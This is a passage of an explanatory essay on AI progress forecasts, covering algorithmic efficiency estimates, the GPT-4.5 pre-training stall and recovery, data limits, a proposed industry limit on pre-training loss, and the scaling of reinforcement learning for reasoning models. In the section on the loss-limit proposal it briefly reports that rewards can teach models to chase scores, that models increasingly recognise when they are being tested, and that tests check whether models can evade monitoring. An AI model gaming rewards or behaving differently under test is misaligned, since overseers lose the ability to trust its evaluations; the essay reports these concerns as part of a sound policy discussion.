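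These are large extrapolations from small experiments. The multipliers are sensitive to the difference between the exponents, which Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge might narrow with better settings for the LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers well at large scale, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The estimate for 2017 budgets, a 77-fold advantage for the transformer, agrees reasonably well with the 60-fold figure that Ho and colleagues found by other means. The estimate for 2023 budgets has no comparable check, because nobody trains LSTMs that large.

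The different rates lead to very different dates in the simplified calculation:

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 2044 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5 | 2041 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 2039 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | 2.1 | 2036 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's figure, as Alexander gives it | 3.0 | 2032 |

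The choice between them depends partly on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. A developer can therefore record rapid progress relative to an old method without improving on the current one.

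This matters for the verdict on Cotra because she defined her requirement by the architectures of 2020, when transformers were already standard for language and the 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs was no longer available. Without that gain, the reconstruction leaves 3.7 × 2.6, or a factor of about 10, which is some 46% a year from 2017 to 2023. If the unexplained factor of 6.5 also belongs to those years, the rate is about 100%. Both rates are above her 30%, so her estimate was probably too low, but the 200% that Alexander compares it with may be due in large part to the switch to transformers, which came before her starting point. However, the reconstruction stops in 2023 and omits reasoning models. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates the switch to reasoning models with ten times the pre-training compute, though these models cost more to use.

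The results also undermine an assumption in nearly all of these forecasts, including Cotra's and Aschenbrenner's, that growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency are independent and can simply be multiplied. The estimate that the transformer's advantage grows by 63% a year assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies that the advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew by only 50% a year, the advantage would grow by about 15% a year, even if researchers were just as inventive. A shortage of chips or electricity would then slow growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency.

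It could also slow the search for new methods. A method that helps more at larger scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers without large budgets could discard it. If most of the past gain came from one new architecture and one corrected rule, future progress may depend on similarly rare discoveries, which a steady annual percentage describes poorly. In that case the innovation premise depends on the continuation premise, and a forecaster who is wrong about the supply of compute will probably be wrong about algorithms too.

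## GPT-4.5 and the doubts about pre-training

Cotra's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts both assume that developers will keep training larger models and that larger models will keep getting better. In late 2024, news reports suggested that this had stopped at OpenAI. The reports concerned pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The scaling laws describe this stage, so if larger models stopped improving there, that would be direct evidence against the forecasts' assumption.

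Sceptics had expected such a failure for years. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, that the field might already be close to diminishing returns, and that predicting words better was not the same as understanding them. Marcus was too early on diminishing returns, since ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4, a clear advance on its predecessors, within about a year. In early 2024 he predicted that there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level by the end of the year and no massive advance beyond it. That was roughly right, unless one counts OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, as one.

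### From Orion to GPT-4.5

The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers doubted that it was reliably better at coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was no wall, but neither he nor the news outlets published any measurements.

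In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pre-training as the field knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing while the supply of text doesn't, because there is only one internet, and he compared data to a fossil fuel. He did not claim that the scaling laws had failed. He gave no date for the end of pre-training, so nobody can check whether the prediction is right.

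OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far, but did not publish how much compute was used to train it. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so by Karpathy's ratio GPT-4.5 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶.

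OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason step by step before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

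GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row, and by a wide margin in three of them. It was also far more accurate than o3-mini on factual questions, but o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model, beat it in science, mathematics and programming. OpenAI charged thirty times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API that July.

### Why the gain looked small

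The returns from extra compute may have fallen below what the scaling laws predict. They may instead have matched the laws, which predict only small reductions in loss at this scale. Or developers may have found a better use for the compute. These explanations have different consequences for forecasts, because only the first contradicts the continuation premise.

For almost two years nobody outside OpenAI could check the first explanation, because the company kept its losses secret. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). His figures are for base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further, and he calls the loss by another name, log-perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of code from its own software,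 which it had held out of training.

On that set, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, which is 3.7% lower than GPT-4's loss of about 0.91. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted to general text, gives a fall of about 2.3% for a tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4's scale. The comparison is rough, because code is easier to predict than prose. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new way of splitting text into tokens with GPT-4o. Measured from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 instead, the fall is 3.1%. Either way, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as a scaling law with a floor would predict.

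The first explanation may still be partly right. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 8%, from about 0.99 to 0.91, and Epoch AI estimates that compute grew about eightfold. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew by a similar multiple, but the loss fell by less than half as much. The formula predicts shrinking gains, but not such a steep decline. Better methods may have contributed more to the earlier step, or the change of tokens may have distorted the comparison.

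There is stronger evidence that developers had found a better use for the compute. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, answered Pachocki in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out the advantages and drawbacks of the measure. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures from his comparison of losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

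| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI's larger pre-training run added 10 points to GPT-4o's score. Reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model according to whether it succeeds at tasks, added 15.5 points in o1 and 22 in o3 with almost no change in the loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

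OpenAI had been working on this alternative, reasoning models, for more than a year by the time Orion disappointed its testers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that a project called RLSlow produced results in mid-2023 that convinced him the company could scale up the training of such models.

The next flagship model fits this account. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 was the first main release in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Its analysts argued that OpenAI had until then spent so little on reinforcement learning, compared with pre-training, that it could multiply that spending many times over at modest cost. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have been slower and more expensive, and competitors were close behind. The analysts expected the fall in compute to be temporary, because once the two stages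 cost similar amounts, further progress would require spending more on both. The fall is therefore weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working.

### How much text is left

Sutskever's argument about data doesn't depend on this, because text could run out even if the scaling laws hold. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for how much developers can gain by training on the same text more than once. If trends continued, they expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

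A short calculation shows how far away that is in compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. The compute for a run on *D* tokens is then

$$C \approx 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

By this formula, a training run of GPT-4.5's estimated size needs about 26 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the stock. A run that used all 300 trillion would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 135 times GPT-4.5's compute. If compute per run grew fourfold every year, developers would reach that point in the second half of 2028. In practice, they train smaller models on more text, since small models cost less to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the stock would run out at only 27 times GPT-4.5's compute, in the middle of 2027. These dates would be later if compute per run grows more slowly,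 as it seems to have done since GPT-4.5. They would be sooner if a developer can obtain only part of the stock, which is likely because much of it is on platforms that do not share it.

Developers can reuse text up to a point. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on the same data many times over and fitted a formula for what the repetitions are worth:

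$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* the number of passes after the first, *D′* the equivalent amount of fresh text, and *R*\* a constant of about 15. Four passes over a dataset are worth about 3.7 times its size in fresh text, which is almost no loss. Sixteen passes are worth between ten and eleven times its size, and further passes can never raise this above about sixteen times. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition, so multiplying their 300 trillion by this factor would count it twice.

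Text written by models is a less certain substitute. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained over several generations on each other's output lose rare information first and eventually produce nonsense. They replaced human text with generated text, which a sensible developer would avoid. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added generated text to the human text instead, and their models did not collapse.

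Researchers have since studied how much generated text helps. Feiyang Kang and colleagues tested several mixtures of generated and original text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With a large data budget, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds original ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on the originals alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such advantage, and textbook-style generated text alone did worse in many domains. Rephrasing seems to help a model learn more from existing text, which would postpone the limit without removing it.

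Data selection may matter more than data quantity. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They could not compare losses because the training data differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of about 44, or a factor of 1.9 a year. Gundlach and colleagues had used a factor of only 3 for better data in their accounts of algorithmic progress.

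Patel and Han worked with at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times less than a run of 10²⁶, and their results were noisy. Some improvements to models help only at large scale, so the experiment probably understates them. Still, it weakens the simple version of the data argument, which counts tokens as if all text were equal, because developers have been getting more out of each token every year by filtering and choosing text better. Forecasters still have reason to worry, because gains from filtering must end when a dataset contains little worth removing.

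### The return to pre-training

Developers began to speak well of pre-training again in late 2025. When Google released Gemini 3 that November, Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the project, credited improvements in both pre-training and later training. He said the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any he had seen and that he saw no sign of a limit. Vinyals was praising his own company's product, and Google published no loss or compute figures to support his claims.

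OpenAI's figures are also self-reported, but they are more specific. Cotra and colleagues, writing for METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the data as confirming his view since 2025 that pre-training still worked but had become dull next to reinforcement learning. thezvi focuses on the earlier part of the same graph. Apart from GPT-4.5, he sees little change in OpenAI's pre-training between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so nearly all the progress in those years came from later stages of training. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, although GPT-5.5 still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. The two readings are compatible. OpenAI's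 released base models did stall for more than two years. The sceptics of 2024 had noticed a real stall, but they were wrong to infer that it would last.

The sudden bend in the curve may exaggerate what happened. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts this, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test set also consists of code, so a developer who puts more code into the training mix will lower the loss on it even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. Raschka says pre-training teams now adjust the proportion of code, among other things.

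*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an undramatic explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then applied these improvements in several larger runs in quick succession, using computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime. The argument relies on second-hand information, but OpenAI's own account is similar. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation of its research. If so, the steep line partly reflects delayed progress, and we should not expect it to stay that steep.

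More compute alone can hardly explain the fall in loss. GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.034 with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of about 0.76, another 0.116 lower. At the same rate, that drop would have taken 3.4 tenfold increases, or some 2,600 times the compute of GPT-4.5, which no developer has. Better data and methods must account for much of the difference, unless the measurement is badly off. Anthropic's disclosures suggest the same. IT之家 reports that Kaplan said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. That is less than half the compute estimated for GPT-4.5.

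The recovery of pre-training therefore supports the innovation premise at least as much as the continuation premise. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the improvement came from scale. Neither company has published such a graph.

### How the sceptics' predictions fared

Thane Ruthenis made testable predictions in *A Bear Case* (2025), published on LessWrong six days after GPT-4.5's release. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He expected the same of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, which he assumed would use about 1,000 and 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and which he thought OpenAI might train by 2029. He predicted that they would bring subtle improvements and meaningless benchmark gains, but no paradigm change. He accepted the scaling laws but argued that they measure perplexity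 rather than general intelligence or usefulness.

The prediction about GPT-5 was correct if it concerned pre-training, since OpenAI's base models up to GPT-5.2 were no better than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI had not trained a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which was the experiment he had in mind, and he had himself guessed that the company would give the name GPT-5 to something else. If the prediction concerned what the systems could do, it failed six weeks after his post, when the reasoning model o3 came out. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5, a larger gain than GPT-4.5's 10 points over GPT-4o. GPT-5 replaced o3 in August.

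His prediction about the later models seems to have held up less well. OpenAI reports that models with a loss below 0.8 showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If the company's account is even roughly accurate, the improvements were not subtle. Ruthenis's prediction was about enormous amounts of compute, and nobody has trained a model with 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. But he expected little improvement from a great deal of compute, and developers have so far achieved more with much less. His larger claim, that no known method will lead to AGI, remains open.

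Two Stanford University reports from 2026 seem to disagree because they assess different things. The AI Index, a yearly collection of data about the field, found no plateau in what AI systems can do. It looks at finished systems, whose scores include the effects of reinforcement learning, reasoning time and tools. AI100, a study that a panel of experts produces about every five years, looked at scaling, one way of improving those systems, and concluded that it was running short of data and becoming too costly. Both conclusions could have been true in 2025, when o3 outscored GPT-4.5 without a better base model.

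The evidence from 2026 counts more heavily against AI100's verdict if it means that pre-training is nearly exhausted, because the loss has since fallen faster than before. A weaker reading, that developers can no longer afford to improve models simply by enlarging them, fits the modest compute used for the new Claude models quite well. It is also less of a problem for forecasts, most of which already assume better algorithms.

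### A proposal to limit the loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose a limit on them. He thinks a model's intelligence comes from its ability to predict, or equivalently to compress, a large body of data, and that techniques such as reinforcement learning then bring that intelligence out. He lists the abilities that appeared as the loss fell. The middle column below shows each loss as the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token.

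| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, which OpenAI cannot specify |

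He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on how low a model's loss is together with other measurements, and not to go past it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He considers this urgent because AI systems might set off a rapid series of advances in pre-training as early as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would keep up.

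The proposal assumes a strong version of the sufficiency premise, that lower loss brings new and general abilities. The table supports this only in hindsight. Free Press Journal reports that he admitted it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted it. thezvi accepts the account of the mathematical results but questions whether lower loss caused them, since everything about the models improves over time and the loss would correlate with their abilities anyway. The figures for o1 and o3 show that large gains can also come without any fall in the loss.

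Pachocki himself names several of the weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their losses are not directly comparable. The loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses advances outside pre-training. Nobody knows the floor for this code either. If it is 0.5, the fall from 0.876 to 0.76 removed 31% of the avoidable error, but if it is zero, the fall removed only 13%. Pachocki expects ever smaller reductions near the floor to correspond to ever larger leaps in ability, which would make it hard to set a limit safely.

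Comparing different developers' models may be the easiest problem to solve. Microsoft tested its base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's test set with the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819, close to the loss of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For developers who split text into tokens differently, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which divides the error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

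Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he opposes using it as the main limit. His best example, according to IT之家, is GPT-4.5, which a limit on loss would have stopped before o3, although o3 is more capable. He also expects developers to game the measure or put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. Larger pre-trained models may even behave better. Anthropic's automated tests gave its small Haiku 5.5 a misalignment score of 3.19 and its large Fable 5.2 a score of 2.67, but such scores are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before developers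 use a new model to build its successor.

Pachocki's proposal is not yet a rule that anyone could follow. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that it does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. There may be little time to settle these points. A developer would reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the rate Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. A binding agreement would also add a condition that the forecasts of Cotra and Aschenbrenner leave out, because the continuation premise could then fail through the developers' own choice even if the scaling laws still held.

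## Reasoning models, a second way to scale

Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write out intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 that December. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The developers of these models scaled up reinforcement learning and inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer a question.

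### How the training works

Earlier models could reason step by step when a user asked them to, but they were imitating both the good and bad reasoning in their training text. Reinforcement learning instead favours whatever reasoning leads to a correct answer. This training requires tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version of the procedure. The model makes 16 attempts at the same problem. In each one it can write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and another 2,000 for the solution. A program gives each attempt a reward *r*, and the training algorithm compares that reward with the average of the group:

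$$\text{advantage}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

Suppose a correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

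Longer reasoning helps because a transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a model that writes ten thousand tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers at once. It can also build on its intermediate results. In training, the reasoning tends to grow so long that researchers have to cut it off.

At first, the extra training took little compute. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental precursor of R1, reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.7 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, and 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The margins of error for R1 and GPT-4.5 overlap, so the two are best regarded as equals. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the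 estimate for all of R1's training, including pre-training, is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

### Who had expected it

Reasoning models kept the transformer but changed how developers train it. Most of the training methods were not new, and Khatri and colleagues assembled their own best recipe from existing methods. This change was much smaller than the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and it did not introduce the new architecture that some sceptics say AGI will need.

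Aschenbrenner came closest to predicting reasoning models. A few months before o1, he included room to reason step by step among his "unhobbling" gains. Researchers also knew that compute used at inference can partly replace compute used in training. Andy Jones had measured this trade-off in 2021, using programs that play the board game Hex.

Cotra's model did not treat inference separately, so a gain of this kind could only count as part of the steady improvement in algorithms she assumed. If switching to reasoning models had the same effect as using ten times the pre-training compute, as one estimate suggests, it was equivalent to almost nine years of progress at her rate of 30% a year, or two years at Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

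The switch is also relevant to Cotra's horizons. A reasoning model may write 14,000 tokens before it gets feedback on its answer. At a reading speed of five tokens a second, that is about 47 minutes, well beyond the 17-minute limit of her short horizon. Yet the reinforcement learning used only a few percent as much compute as pre-training, because the model could already solve some of the problems when it began. That supports a possibility she had allowed for, that a model trained on quick feedback can learn longer tasks with little extra compute.

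The sceptics who were right about OpenAI's stall in pre-training did not foresee that reasoning models would make up for it. This is a success for the innovation premise, but only one. Two examples, the transformer in 2017 and the reasoning model in 2024, are too few for forecasters to establish how often such methods arrive.

### Curves with a ceiling

Pre-training had scaling laws from 2020, but for reinforcement learning nobody had published anything comparable until Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

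$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *R* is the pass rate after training with compute *C*, *R*₀ the pass rate at the start, and *A* the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In the largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

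The curve's shape is less encouraging for anyone hoping to scale reinforcement learning indefinitely. With *B* at about 2, as in their best recipe, a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from 10% of its possible gain to 90%. Another tenfold increase adds only the remaining 10%. That recipe levelled off at a pass rate of about 61%.

The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the method, and researchers can raise it. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% for a simpler algorithm. Allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling. A much larger model outperformed the small one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Developers can therefore keep gaining from reinforcement learning if they keep improving the base model and the training problems, so it complements pre-training more than it replaces it.

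Khatri and colleagues tested mainly on held-back problems from the collection they had trained on, so their curves are weak evidence of general ability. In runs with small batches, the score on those problems kept rising after performance on other benchmarks had stopped improving.

### New abilities or old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability and only makes a model better at finding solutions its base model could already reach. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

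Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. It will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Suppose training then raises its success rate on this problem to 60% but lowers its rate on another from 1% to zero. The trained model does far better with one attempt at each problem, but with 256 attempts at each, the base model will probably solve both and the trained model only one. Yue and colleagues found that training often narrowed the range of solvable problems in this way, and that the base models already sometimes produced the reasoning the trained models used. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

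Other researchers disagree. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues in its title, which claims that training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can take a model beyond its base.

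The training rule suggests how both sides could be right. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Training on a fixed set of problems will then mostly sharpen skills the model already has. But practice on easier problems may raise the model's chance of solving harder ones until it can learn from those too. A long training run or a well-chosen curriculum would give this time to happen.

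The distinction matters less for forecasts than it seems to. As with the sums that counted only if all ten tokens were right, a model that becomes more reliable at each step can go from almost never finishing a long task to finishing it often. It then becomes useful for that task, even if it has learned nothing new on the strict definition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the related point that scaled-up reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of inference made possible before.

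The dispute matters more for where future gains will come from. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning uses up what pre-training has put into a model, and further progress requires a better base model. Pachocki similarly holds that reinforcement learning brings out intelligence acquired in pre-training, and the larger model's higher ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments is also consistent with this view.

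### Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, the philosopher who doubted OpenAI's loss curve, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that developers would soon be unable to afford further gains from reinforcement learning. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that each covered roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

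Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is half as steep, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute. A chart from the launch of o3 is consistent with this, showing the score rising from 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase. As a rule of thumb, ten times the reinforcement learning compute raises the score about as much as three times the inference compute.

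Ord then converts this into generations of GPT models, each with about 100 times the pre-training compute of the last. He uses an estimate from Jones and Epoch AI that matching 100 times the training compute requires about 1,000 times the inference compute. Doubling the orders of magnitude again, from three to six, gives a million times the reinforcement learning compute for one generation's worth of improvement.

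Developers had nevertheless been able to scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they started from so little. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Total compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
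| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each step brings the same improvement, but the first adds 9% to the cost of training and the last multiplies it by nine. Ord inferred from a chart by Elon Musk's company xAI that its model Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and he thought the other leading developers were not far behind. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 lies between the second and third rows, which would allow another fairly cheap step. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. After that, improvement would have to come from more inference, which developers pay for every time someone asks a question.

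In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he explains the poor returns. In pre-training, a model learns up to 16 bits from each token early on and a few bits later. In reinforcement learning, it may write 14,000 tokens and get only one bit of information, which is whether its answer was right. At three bits a token, pre-training supplies about 43,000 times as much information for the same number of tokens. However, a bit about whether a proof works may be worth more than a bit about the next word in a web page.

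How soon the slowdown comes depends heavily on the slope. If reinforcement learning starts with as much compute as pre-training, a million-fold increase in it multiplies the total by about 500,000. If training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, that would take nine and a half years, though Ord points out that it would also take a million data centres and five years of the world's electricity. If better algorithms doubled the slope, the same gain would need only a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning. The total would then grow 500 times, which would take four and a half years at the same rate. A generation of pre-training, at 100 times the compute, takes a little over three. Ord's conclusion that reinforcement learning scales worse than pre-training would still hold, but his conclusion that it is nearly finished depends on a slope he read from a chart without numbers.

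### Epoch AI's reply

In its February 2026 response, Epoch AI accepted that reasoning models improve largely by writing more, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task a model can already do. But it found the evidence on the slope weak, because it came from a few points on unlabelled charts. It cited Khatri and colleagues, whose recipe improved more than twice as steeply as an older algorithm, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

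Epoch AI's main objection was that inference is quickly getting cheaper. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models catch up with larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely and chips improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% of the problems right on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, then after two to three years a hundred times as much inference costs no more than the original amount did.

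This reply is strong for anyone who can wait for prices to fall, but weaker for those who need the best model now. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that developers achieved much of the progress only by using more expensive models. Epoch AI itself warns that small distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the fall in cost.

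Higher inference costs don't necessarily mean worse value, either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks. A model uses more tokens to write a whole program than to write one line, just as a person would need more hours. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from an unsustainable increase in inference. If so, the cost of inference is best compared with what a person would charge for the same work.

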